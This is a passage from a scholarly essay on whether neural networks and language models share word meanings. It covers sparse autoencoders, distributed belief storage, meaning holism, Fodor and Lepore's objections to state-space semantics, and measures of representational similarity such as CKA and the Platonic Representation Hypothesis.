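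The main tool for this search is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on a model's activations. Its middle layer has many more units than the layer of the model it studies. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard equations. From an activation vector *x*, the autoencoder computes a much longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

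z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The function *f* sets most of the entries of *z* to zero. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the model's activation space, and the matching entry of *z* gives the strength of that direction in *x*. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the active features, because otherwise the autoencoder could copy its input. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers then examine which texts activate each unit of the middle layer and give the unit a label.

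Chalmers discusses the best-known application, Anthropic's 2024 study of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest autoencoder had 34 million units, with around 100 active at a time. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although Claude itself did the interpreting. One unit responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and to pictures of it, and somewhat to other bridges. When the researchers amplified that unit's direction, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge.

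More recent work by Korznikov and colleagues gives reasons for caution. They built artificial 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. In the more realistic version, some features were far more common than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common ones, even though the reconstructions captured about 71% of the variation in the data. The fourth recovered 43%.

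They then tested real activations from the language models Gemma and Llama. They compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had kept the directions or activation patterns at or near random values. The partly random versions scored almost as well on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and slightly better on targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that autoencoders can function alike without reproducing the same features.

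These results are stronger evidence against autoencoders than against separable features, because the artificial activations did consist of separable features and most of the autoencoders missed them. But they also mean that sensible labels for an autoencoder's features are weak evidence that the model uses those features. Even a successful intervention shows only that pushing the activations in some direction has a certain effect, which may be true of many directions the model doesn't use as units.

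The pressure to keep few features active also distorts what an autoencoder learns. It may learn one feature for the name "Lily" and another for all other women's names, because if the second feature covered every woman's name, both would have to fire on "Lily". A larger autoencoder may replace separate features for "blue" and "square" with a single feature for blue squares.

Grindrod considers whether features could still be the basic parts of word meanings, so that "king" would consist of something like *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*. He argues that features may be useful for reconstruction without being basic meanings, just as strips cut from printed words may help to rebuild many different words without corresponding to anything in their meanings. For the word "growing" near the start of *Moby-Dick*, one autoencoder had four noticeably active features: forms of "grow", words ending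 in "-ing", words that lead up to "me" or "myself", and verbs related to the body. The "grow" feature accounts for most of the word's meaning, so the analysis hardly breaks that meaning down.

Grindrod therefore treats features, like words, as meaningful items and places both in one network of similarities, which preserves his holism. He also remarks that the autoencoder's flat list of features suggests atomism. The list is compatible with both holism and atomism because it describes the vehicles of meaning without specifying what gives them their content.

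### A network with one more belief

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) give the best argument that distributed storage does matter in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, which predates language models. They argue that distributed storage is incompatible with beliefs as people ordinarily think of them.

People think that someone can gain or lose a single belief. Henry, for example, can wake from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. People also think that a belief can affect someone's reasoning on one occasion and not on another. Suppose a butler says he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau knows that the hotel is closed and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. There is normally a fact about whether Clouseau relied on his belief about the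 hotel, his belief about the train, or both.

Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, 4 hidden units and 1 output unit. They trained it to classify 16 coded sentences, such as "Dogs have fur", as true or false, until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set. They then trained a second network on the same 16 sentences plus one more.

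In a semantic network, the seventeenth belief would be one extra node with its links. But the weights of the two trained networks differed throughout, and no single part of the second network stored the extra belief. Each answer depends on many weights, each of which also affects the answers to many other sentences. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored belief that dogs have fur contributed to a particular answer. They add that the countless networks that could store this belief have nothing in common that a network theorist could describe. This raises the question of whether separately trained networks share representations. If human memory works in this way, they argue, there are no beliefs, just as there is no phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things released.

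This argument counts more against role semantics than for holism. If a belief never acts separately from the network's other beliefs, it has no causal role of its own that could be its meaning. "Dogs have fur" would still have a behavioural role, because the network still answers questions about whether dogs have fur.

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, replies that the argument skips a step, because a belief may have effects through the many parts of a network that together store it, even if no separate part stores it. Similarly, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia causes the disease even if its molecules don't form a natural unit in biochemistry. Egan also cites a simple distributed network, designed by Forster and Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or deleted. Her reply shows that distributed beliefs can have effects, but it doesn't provide a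 way to find out which beliefs a particular network used.

Other critics suggested that the belief is the pattern in the hidden units when the network processes the sentence. Ramsey and colleagues answer that people can believe for years, even while asleep, that kangaroos are marsupials, whereas the pattern lasts only while the network processes that sentence. A disposition to produce the pattern does last, but all such dispositions depend on the same weights, so Ramsey and colleagues see no way for one to be active while another is not.

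They conceded that their argument would be in serious trouble if someone discovered a hidden code that stored propositions separately. Researchers using sparse autoencoders have found something that partly fits this description. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is interpretable, has effects and is active on some occasions but not others, although it shares its units with other features. Grindrod mentions a case resembling Clouseau's, in which researchers traced how a model completes "The capital of the state that contains Dallas is" and found that a feature for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin". So it does make sense to ask whether the representation of Texas played a part.

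As Chalmers points out, though, autoencoders mostly find concepts, such as Texas, whereas what someone believes is a whole proposition. If features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. A list of active concepts also doesn't show whether the model accepts a proposition, has it as a goal or is only supposing it for the sake of argument. Some features may correspond to whole propositions, but there are far too many propositions for each to have its own feature.

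Separable features are also poor candidates for long-standing beliefs, because autoencoders usually find them in activations, whereas a model's lasting knowledge is in its weights. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, consider superposition in the weights a central obstacle to explaining how a model works in general, rather than how it reached one particular answer. Experiments that edit a single stored fact come closer to what Ramsey and colleagues thought was missing, but only if they can change that fact without changing the others.

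### Billions of weights

If a model's knowledge of what words mean is spread across billions of weights, nobody can read the meaning of "salt" off any one weight, and training the model on one subject may disturb what it does with others.

Suppose that, in the three-feature example, further training moves the salt direction until it is only 60 degrees from the dog direction. When only dog is active, reading salt now gives +0.5, which passes the threshold, so the network registers some salt whenever a text mentions dogs. An atomist can say that the salt feature still means salt, because salt is still its typical cause, and that the network now makes mistakes about dogs. A full holist will say that the feature's meaning has changed. They can disagree about this even if they agree about every weight and activation. They would have the same disagreement about a semantic network with one node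 per concept if someone added a link from "dog" to "salt".

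## Similar meanings in place of identical ones

When training moved the salt direction towards the dog direction, the atomist and the full holist disagreed about whether the salt feature had changed its meaning. An obvious compromise is that the feature now means nearly what it meant before. Many holists say the same about people. They concede that no two speakers mean exactly the same thing by "cat", but think most speakers' meanings are similar enough for them to tell each other things, disagree and change their minds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Harman, Block, Brandom and Grindrod among defenders of some version of this view.

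### Beliefs in common

A holist who says that two people's meanings are similar has to explain what makes them similar. Suppose Ann and Ben both believe that cats make good pets, that cats are mammals and that cats are usually smaller than dogs. They seem to mean much the same by "cat". But they share the belief that cats are mammals only if they mean the same by "mammal", which the holist denies. If she says that they mean something similar by "mammal", she has to point to other beliefs they share, perhaps about milk or fur, and the same problem arises for those. Strictly speaking, on her view Ann and Ben share no beliefs, so she can't explain similarity of meaning by counting shared beliefs.

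The holist can break the circle by borrowing the notion of reference from Block's two-factor theory. Two beliefs then match if they have the same truth conditions, however differently the two people think about the subject. Ann's belief that cats are mammals is true in exactly the same cases as Ben's, so the match counts towards the similarity of their meanings. This works, but it makes the holist's account of similarity depend on a separate account of reference. It also applies to a language model only if the model's words refer to something.

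An experimenter could instead match sentences by their spelling, giving two language models the same ten thousand English sentences and counting how many both classify as true. This method assumes nothing about meaning, but it may not reveal much about it. A model trained on British sports pages and one trained on American sports pages would both classify "Football is a team sport" and "Football players get injured" as true, even though "football" would mean a different game in each model.

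Even without the circularity, some words would remain a problem. Someone who has only heard of Omaha and someone who grew up there may share hardly any beliefs about the city. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests combining similarity with Bilgrami's appeal to context. If they are discussing changing planes in Omaha, the few beliefs that matter may well be similar, even though their total beliefs about the city are not.

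### What similarity would have to do

In *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, Fodor and Lepore (1999) ask what use a notion of similar meaning would be if we had one. They argue that it would probably fail at all four jobs they name for a theory of meaning: giving the conditions under which sentences are true, explaining how the meanings of words combine, saying what a good translation preserves, and supporting explanations of people's actions by their beliefs and desires.

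Any theory of English should imply that the sentence "Nixon is dead" is true if and only if Nixon is dead. The usual kind of theory does this by assigning the man to "Nixon" and the property of being dead to "is dead". Fodor and Lepore guess that a similarity theory would instead assign to "is dead" a range of properties similar to being dead. Being comatose on one's deathbed is presumably one of them, but someone in that state is alive. It doesn't help to say that the sentence is *roughly* true if Nixon is in a state similar to being dead, because dogs are similar to cats, yet it isn't even roughly true that dogs are cats.

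That seems right, but it applies only to a theorist who replaces reference with similarity. Block doesn't, because on his view "is dead" applies to exactly the dead, whoever uses it, and only the inner factor of its meaning varies from person to person. Fodor and Lepore acknowledge in a footnote that, as far as they know, nobody has proposed a similarity-based account of what words apply to.

Their argument about composition starts from a principle they think most people accept. Whatever is part of a word's meaning is also part of the meaning of any phrase that contains it, so "brown" contributes the same thing to "brown dog" and "brown cat". They then replace "is part of" with "is similar to part of" throughout and argue that the resulting principle is false. Cats and leopards are both felines, so "cat" is similar in meaning to something in the sentence "The leopard is on the mat". Leopards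 and explosions are both dangerous, so something in that sentence is similar in meaning to something in "The explosion caused a lot of damage". But nothing in the sentence about the explosion is similar in meaning to "cat".

The example shows that each item in a chain can be similar to the next without the first being similar to the last. It isn't a counterexample to the principle, though, because the sentence about the leopard is not a constituent of the sentence about the explosion. If "leopard" keeps its exact meaning inside the longer sentence, then anything similar to that meaning is still similar to part of the sentence's meaning. The argument works only if a word's meaning inside a phrase is merely similar to its meaning elsewhere, and holists needn't accept that about a single speaker at a single time. They do need similar parts to combine into similar wholes, so that if Ann's "pet"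 and "fish" are close to Ben's, her "pet fish" is close to his. Fodor and Lepore don't show that this is false, but it can't be assumed without argument.

The argument about translation depends on the one about composition. English and French each contain infinitely many sentences, so a finite theory of translation has to pair words, such as "cat" with "chat", and give rules for translating the sentences built from them. According to Fodor and Lepore, such rules preserve meaning only if both languages are compositional. If similarity can't support composition, it can't support translation either. But a holist who has an answer to the composition argument can use it here too.

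Explanation by belief and desire is more difficult. Other things being equal, someone who wants *P* and believes that she won't get *P* unless she brings about *Q* will try to bring about *Q*. Fodor and Lepore point out that this fails if what she wants is merely similar to what her belief is about. Imitation diamonds are made to be very like diamonds, but someone who wants a diamond may not want an imitation. A landscape with a tiger in it can look much like one without, and an animal's mind is largely there to notice such differences. Unlike identity, similarity is always in some respect, and it can matter a great deal which respect that is.

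This problem also looks less damaging once we separate comparisons within one mind from comparisons between minds. Marilyn's belief and her desire involve the same concept of a diamond, her own. The holist needs similarity only to compare Marilyn's concept with someone else's, and the general rule about *P* and *Q* doesn't require that comparison.

The point about respects does cause difficulty for a law about a particular content, such as the one about thirsty people and the water in front of them. A chemist might share nearly all of Ann's beliefs about water but think that the water in this building is full of lead. The chemist and Ann would mean very similar things by "water", but the law would fail for the chemist. The holist can fairly reply that laws of this kind hold only "other things being equal", but then high overall similarity doesn't guarantee that two people will do the same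 thing.

Fodor and Lepore expect Paul Churchland, the philosopher they mainly criticize, to answer these objections by saying that he wants to replace the traditional questions about meaning as well as the traditional answers. They are unwilling to give up known problems for the promise of solving others that nobody has yet been able to name.

### Concepts as places in a space

In *Neurosemantics*, Churchland (2007) defines state-space semantics as the view that concepts are points, regions or paths in the space of possible activations of a group of neurons. If the group has 80 neurons, the space has 80 dimensions, and each pattern of activity is one point in it. Learning divides the space into regions, roughly one for each category the network can recognise. The centre of a region is the category's prototype, its most typical case. Concepts are similar when they lie close together, so this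 account of similarity doesn't involve counting beliefs.

Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes an example that Churchland liked, a small face-recognition network from 1990. The network had to determine whether a picture of 64 by 64 pixels showed a face, whether the face was male or female, and whose it was. The training set contained 64 photographs of eleven people and 13 pictures without faces. The network learned this set perfectly, recognised 98% of new photographs of the same people, and was right about the sex of strangers roughly 80% of the time. Its middle layer had separate regions for faces and non-faces. The face region had male and female parts, which contained smaller regions for individuals. Points halfway between the male and female prototypes corresponded to faces of ambiguous sex.

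In early versions of the theory, each axis of the space stood for some property, and a point's meaning depended on how much of each property it registered. Churchland later dropped the axes. In *What Happens to Reliabilism Liberated from Propositional Attitudes?*, he compares the space to a road map. A dot on the map stands for a particular town because of its distances from everything else on the map, not because of its ink or its coordinates. The printer could have turned the whole road system by 45 degrees, and each dot would still stand for the same town. Churchland concludes that anyone who thinks about maps has to be a holist about them, and he thinks the same of concepts.

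If meanings are positions in a space, a holist can say how similar two meanings are without first finding beliefs that two people share. Within one network, she can measure the distance between the two points. Comparing meanings across networks is harder, because no distance is defined between points in different spaces.

### The objection from dimensions

Fodor and Lepore's main objection, in a 1992 book, was that similarity of meaning presupposes sameness of meaning. On Churchland's account, two concepts are similar if they occupy similar positions in the same space. Two people's spaces are the same only if they have the same dimensions. Because concepts close together in the space are supposed to be close in meaning, these must be dimensions of meaning, such as hard to soft or light to heavy. So to say when one of Ann's dimensions is the same as one of Ben's, Churchland needs to say when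 two people mean the same thing, which similarity was supposed to make unnecessary.

Fodor and Lepore illustrate this with Nebraska. Suppose you and I think alike about Nebraska, except that you believe it is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension for nearness to Guadalajara that mine lacks. We can't use the geometry to determine whether our concepts of Nebraska are similar, because it defines distances only within one space.

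People may also give the same dimensions different weights. You and I may agree that being well read is relevant to judging both philosophers and engineers, but I think it matters more for philosophers and you think it matters more for engineers. It also isn't obvious which dimensions to choose. A space that includes nose width may predict which faces look alike, but a space that replaces nose width with body weight won't.

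The dimensions also need meanings. If the dimension of redness gets its meaning from its connections to other concepts, the account is circular. If it gets its meaning because red things cause activity along it, then Fodor and Lepore ask why the concept of a dog couldn't get its meaning from dogs in the same way, in which case its position in the space would have nothing to do with its meaning. Churchland doesn't have a good answer to this question, which comes up again later in the dispute.

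### Distances between colours

In *How Can I Know What You Think?*, Laakso and Cottrell (1998) accept that a point's meaning depends on its relations to other points, but they deny that comparing two networks requires matching their dimensions. They compare the distances between points within each network rather than the points' positions.

Suppose that we show the same *m* stimuli to network X and network Y. Let X_i be the list of activations that stimulus *i* produces in the middle layer of X. The distance between two stimuli in X is

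d_X(i, j) = ‖X_i − X_j‖,

and likewise for Y. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs of stimuli, so each network yields a list of that many numbers. The similarity of the networks is the correlation between the two lists:

r = Σ(d_X − d̄_X)(d_Y − d̄_Y) / √[Σ(d_X − d̄_X)² × Σ(d_Y − d̄_Y)²],

where each sum runs over all the pairs and a bar marks an average. If pairs that are far apart in one network are also far apart in the other, *r* is close to 1. If there is no relation, it is about 0.

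Two networks can be compared by the distances between their representations even if they have different numbers of dimensions. Suppose network X has two units in its middle layer and represents crimson as (0, 0), scarlet as (1, 0) and navy blue as (4, 3). Network Y has three units and represents them as (1, 1, 1), (1, 3, 1) and (1, 9, 7). The comparison doesn't require matching the coordinates of X with those of Y. The distances in X are 1 from crimson to scarlet, 5 from crimson to navy and about 4.24 from scarlet to navy, and in Y they are 2, 10 and about 8.49. Every distance in Y is twice the corresponding one in X, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1. Shifting, rotating, reflecting or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change this correlation.

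To try this out, Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each sample they had measurements of light at wavelengths from 400 to 700 nanometres, and they kept twelve of these. They presented the samples in four different encodings, which they compared to the sense organs of four species:

- The "real" encoding gave the twelve measurements as numbers between 0 and 1.
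- The "binary" encoding wrote each measurement as eight zeros and ones, 96 inputs in all.
- The "gaussian" encoding spread each measurement over five units, as a bump centred on its value.
- The "sequential" encoding ignored the light altogether and gave only the three digits of the sample's number in the list, so that sample 345 became 0.3, 0.4, 0.5.

They trained five networks on each encoding, with three units in the middle layer and different random starting weights. The 627 samples give 196,251 pairwise distances per network. These distances always correlated above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding. Between networks with different encodings, the correlations were above 0.8 when both encodings were real, binary or gaussian, and somewhat lower when one was sequential.

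A second experiment used only real and sequential encodings and varied the size of the middle layer from one unit to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task. Among the rest, networks of different sizes that shared an encoding had an average correlation of 0.93. Distances in the middle layer correlated with distances between the inputs at only 0.23 for the real encoding and 0.33 for the sequential one, so the middle layer was not just copying the input.

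So neither the number of neurons nor the starting weights matter much. The evidence about different senses is much weaker. Laakso and Cottrell had expected their encodings to be quite unlike one another, but the real and gaussian inputs correlated almost perfectly before any training, and the binary inputs correlated with both at about 0.6. Three of the four encodings were therefore rather similar. Only the sequential encoding was really different, and even it gave some information about colour, because the list was in order of colour, with 115 reds followed by 120 yellows and so on. In the second experiment, the correlation between real and sequential networks was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell think shorter training probably explains this, but they didn't check.

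Townsend repeated the experiments and got similar results, but also found a weakness in the measure. He trained networks to recognise people in two sets of photographs, one of 10 people and one of 15. For each set he trained 105 networks, with between 5 and 25 units in the middle layer. The networks were much alike by Laakso and Cottrell's measure, with average correlations of 0.83 and 0.74. He then replaced each person's photographs with their average point, the prototype, and compared the distances between prototypes across networks. The correlation was only 0.07 for both sets. The networks were alike in grouping photographs of the same person together, but hardly alike at all in which people they represented as similar. This is a serious failure, since Churchland thinks that the distances between prototypes reflect how similar the categories are. For larger networks, with 80 units, the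 correlations between prototype distances were much higher, at 0.81 and 0.82.

A simple calculation shows how the two results can differ so much. Suppose that two networks each pack colour samples into the same five tight clumps of equal size. About a fifth of all pairs then lie within a clump, at a distance of nearly 0. Suppose also that the other distances average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and that the distances between clumps in one network are unrelated to those in the other. The covariance of the two lists of distances is 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, the variance of each is 0.8 × 1.04 − 0.64 = 0.192, and the correlation is 0.16/0.192, or about 0.83. Two networks can therefore score above 0.8 merely because both were trained to sort colours into the same five groups.

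This probably isn't the whole explanation of Laakso and Cottrell's results. Their diagrams for two of the networks group the colours in ways that look natural to people, and Townsend found that colour networks, unlike his small face networks, develop consistent arrangements that match human judgements of colour. But the correlation over all the samples can't establish that by itself.

Neuroscientists now use a closely related method, representational similarity analysis, to compare brains with one another and with artificial networks, and critics raise similar objections to it. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that it has produced contradictory findings because researchers use it to draw mistaken conclusions about mechanisms. Brown and Farivar, in *The topology of representational geometry*, argue that comparing distances pair by pair cannot capture the shape of a representational space.

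### Neurons and properties

Churchland said in 1998 that Laakso and Cottrell had answered the objection from dimensions. Fodor and Lepore replied that he had confused neural space with semantic space. The dimensions of a neural space are neurons, and a position in it records how active each one is, whereas the dimensions of a semantic space are properties, such as hardness, and a position records what someone thinks a thing is like. Laakso and Cottrell compared networks with different numbers of neurons, but Fodor and Lepore had asked how people with different beliefs can have similar concepts. They compare the question about neurons to asking how a valve and a transistor can both be amplifiers, which they consider interesting but say has nothing in particular to do with meaning.

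They also argue that answering one question wouldn't answer the other. They take Churchland to be saying that if my space fits inside yours, my states are a subset of yours. Suppose my semantic space has three dimensions, for hardness, colour and weight, and yours has those three and others. We agree about where rocks belong on the three we share. But you also have a dimension for how animate things are, and you think rocks are much more animate than turtles. Our concepts of a rock no longer seem similar, although my space fits inside yours. Adding a dimension can undo a similarity, just as learning what else someone believes can make us doubt that she means what we do.

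This is a good objection to fitting one space inside another, but Laakso and Cottrell's method instead compares the distances between points within each space. It would detect a difference between someone who thinks rocks are animate and someone who doesn't. Rocks would be far from bricks and anvils in the first person's space and close to them in the second's, so the distances that involve rocks wouldn't match. However, this mismatch might not affect the overall score much. With 627 stimuli, each figures in only 626 of the 196,251 distances, about 0.3%, so two networks could have completely different concepts of a rock and still score very high. An experimenter who cared about rocks would have to correlate only the distances from rocks to everything else.

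Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, offers Churchland a different defence. The objection from dimensions depends on each neuron standing for a property, so that an extra neuron adds an extra property. Shea thinks that clusters of points carry the content, not single neurons, so two networks with different numbers of neurons can represent the same things if they sort the same samples into the same clusters. He regards a high score on Laakso and Cottrell's test as strong evidence of shared content, at least for networks that learned to give the same answers about the same samples, but not as necessary for it, because two networks might have clusters for the same five colours and arrange them differently.

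A role semanticist can't accept this defence as it stands, because Shea makes the networks comparable by giving up holism. He uses distances to find the clusters, but he takes a cluster's content to be what it refers to, and its distance from other clusters isn't part of that content. If blue and purple are neighbours in one network and far apart in another, Shea says that both networks represent blue and purple, whereas Churchland would have to say that the networks have different concepts.

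Fodor and Lepore also demand a reason to treat distances between activations as meanings at all, and this part of their reply survives. Laakso and Cottrell don't give one. They reason that if state-space semantics is right, then points in two networks have the same content when their distances from other points match. This refutes the claim that nobody could ever compare two such spaces, but it doesn't show that state-space semantics is right. Chater (2000), in *Contrary Views*, made the same complaint from cognitive science, writing that there was "not even the ghost of a theory of meaning for activation vectors". That is too strong, since Shea's theory is one and Churchland's is at least a sketch of another, but we can't tell which of them to believe from a correlation between two sets of distances.

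### Pairing by stimulus

Laakso and Cottrell's method must pair each point in one network with a point in the other before it can compare distances. It pairs them by stimulus, so the point that sample 345 produces in X goes with the point that sample 345 produces in Y. This avoids the circle about shared beliefs, because the pairing assumes only that both networks received input from the same piece of coloured card. It doesn't require them to mean the same by "mammal" or anything else.

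Matching distances alone aren't enough to give two networks similar meanings. A network that sorts sounds could by chance have the same pattern of distances as one that sorts colours, but its point for a high note still wouldn't mean blue. Churchland accepts this. In a passage from 1998 that Shea quotes, he makes a point's content depend on its causal relations to stable features of the environment as well as on its position among the other points. Fodor and Lepore can then repeat their question about dogs. If causes settle that two points are both about sample 345, it isn't clear why meaning needs the distances too. The best answer is probably Block's, that the causes settle what a point refers to and the distances settle how the network represents it. That makes state-space semantics a two-factor theory, so it faces the usual questions about how the two factors fit together.

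In a language model, the stimuli are words. An experimenter can give two models the word "cat" in the same sentences and pair the resulting vectors, and researchers have made many comparisons of this kind between large modern networks. But the coloured card was outside both networks, and they could be right or wrong about it. A word doesn't provide this independent check, because we are trying to find out what the models mean by it. The problem is clearer when one model reads only English and the other only French. Pairing the vectors for "cat" and "chat" then requires a dictionary, whose author has already decided which words mean the same. Avoiding this would require matching the two systems using only the distances between vectors within each, with no pairs given in advance.

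### How similar is similar enough

Suppose these problems can be solved and we can measure how similar two models' meanings are. We might then propose that the models share a meaning if their similarity exceeds some threshold, such as a correlation of 0.8.

One difficulty is that sharing a meaning would no longer carry over from one pair to the next. If A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A ought to mean the same as C. With correlations this fails. If A correlates with B at 0.8, and B with C at 0.8, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

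0.8 × 0.8 − √(1 − 0.8²) × √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28.

Raising the threshold only delays the problem. If each checkpoint of a model correlates with the next at 0.99, then after twelve steps the last may no longer correlate positively with the first. Real checkpoints may not drift that far, but an engineer who compares only neighbouring ones wouldn't know if they did.

Another difficulty is that the number depends on the measure. Townsend reports a formula of Churchland's own, which works from the distances between prototypes:

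similarity = 1 − the average of |AB − A′B′| / (AB + A′B′),

where AB is the distance between two prototypes in one network and A′B′ is the corresponding distance in the other. Applied to the small example of crimson, scarlet and navy, it gives 0.67, because every distance in Y is twice as long as in X. The correlation is 1. Whether those two networks agree perfectly or only moderately depends on whether scale matters to meaning, and neither formula can settle that.

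The lack of a threshold for similarity of meaning need not be a problem in everyday use. People use "tall" and "similar in taste" without one, and the holist can say that meanings are close enough when the conversation succeeds. But what counts as success varies. Two models' concepts of water may be close enough for both to answer questions about cooking, but not questions about lead pipes. An experimenter therefore can't use an overall similarity score to determine whether a finding about one model's beliefs will hold for another. She has to decide which inferences the finding depends on and check that the two models agree on those.

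## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

The colour networks that Laakso and Cottrell compared had ten units or fewer in their middle layers. Researchers now compare models with thousands of units in every layer in similar ways. Several groups report that separately trained models become more alike as they improve, even though they start from different random weights and often differ in design and training data. If these models arrange words in much the same way, the objection that no two systems share a meaning looks weaker, at least on a theory that locates meaning in such arrangements.

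### Two measures of agreement

Most of this work uses one of two measures. For both, as for Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances, researchers give each model the same inputs, such as a thousand captions, and compare the activations in a chosen layer of each.

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the similarities among the inputs at once. Let *X* be the table of activations from one model, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, after subtracting each column's average. Let *Y* be the same table for the other model. Then

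CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of a table's entries. The score runs from 0 to 1. As with the correlation of distances, rotating or uniformly stretching either space doesn't change it, but stretching one direction more than another does. The directions in which the inputs vary most have the most influence on it.

The other measure is the overlap of nearest neighbours. For each input *i*, we find the *k* inputs closest to it in model A, N_A(i), and the *k* closest in model B, N_B(i). The score is the average over all inputs of

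|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k,

which is the share of neighbours that the two models have in common.

Suppose that two toy models each place five words on a line, and *k* is 2.

| Word | Place in A | Place in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 2 of 2 |
| wolf | 1 | 3 | dog, cat | dog, cat | 2 of 2 |
| cat | 3 | 0 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 2 of 2 |
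| salt | 10 | 50 | sugar, cat | sugar, wolf | 1 of 2 |
| sugar | 12 | 53 | salt, cat | salt, wolf | 1 of 2 |

The overlap is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/5 = 0.8. If *k* is 1, it drops to 0.6, because "dog" is closest to "wolf" in A and to "cat" in B, and the nearest neighbor of "cat" also differs. The overlap ignores distance, so moving salt and sugar a million places further along the line in B wouldn't change it. CKA uses distances, and here it is 0.94. With one unit per model, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation. Nearly all of that score comes from the gap between the animals and the other two words, so the difference in which word is closest to "dog" barely affects it.

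### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) started the current debate by proposing that neural networks with different training data, tasks and even kinds of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of one world, and a good enough network would recover the same structure from either.

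Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of tasks had the most similar representations. They then compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models only the captions. This is a harder test than giving two language models the same sentence, because a picture and its caption have no surface features in common. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours matched those of the vision models, but the highest overlap was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether this was poor agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

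Huh and colleagues suggested three causes of convergence. Models trained on more tasks have fewer possible solutions, because fewer solutions work well for all the tasks. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues think this tendency grows with size.

They also derived a candidate for the endpoint. Suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and one description. Certain networks that learn which observations occur together will then arrange them so that the similarity of *a* and *b* is, up to a constant,

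log [P(a | b) / P(a)],

which measures how much more often *a* occurs near *b* than its overall frequency would suggest. For words, this is a distributional role and not an inferential one, so even complete convergence of this kind would leave a role semanticist with more to show. Huh and colleagues also admit that real pictures and sentences don't match one to one, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

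### Chance, sample size and pairing

A score of 0.16 means little until we know what unrelated models would score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that the overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the usual numbers in this debate, that is about 0.01. CKA has a bigger problem, because its chance level rises with the number of units. For random noise with *d* units in each model, CKA is roughly d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 units and 1,024 inputs. Real activations are less evenly spread than noise, so their chance level is lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the score alone.

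Better models also tend to have more layers. Researchers usually report the best score among all pairs of layers, so deeper models get more chances to score high by luck. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, and recalculated the best score each time. They counted only how far the real score exceeded roughly the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, this correction reduced the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85.

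In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, and the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Among 1,024 pictures there may be only a few cars, so both models will pick them as neighbours of any other car. Among millions, the vision model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in collections of a million or more. The overlap between vision and language also held steady if the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1% of the total. So vision and language models agree about broad categories but not about close resemblances.

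The overlap fell again when they dropped the assumption that each picture has one caption and allowed up to 11 captions per picture, or 12 pictures per caption. They blame much of this drop on the measure, which can't distinguish real disagreement from a difference in how many near-duplicates the pictures and captions contain.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer become more like vision models as they improve on tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this largely to poor captions. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general-knowledge test and similarity to a vision model was 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy captions but 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 with the detailed captions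 cut to a tenth of their length, so length alone doesn't explain the difference. Scores on arithmetic word problems showed no significant correlation with similarity to the vision model, which suggests that what the models share has more to do with knowledge of things than with reasoning.

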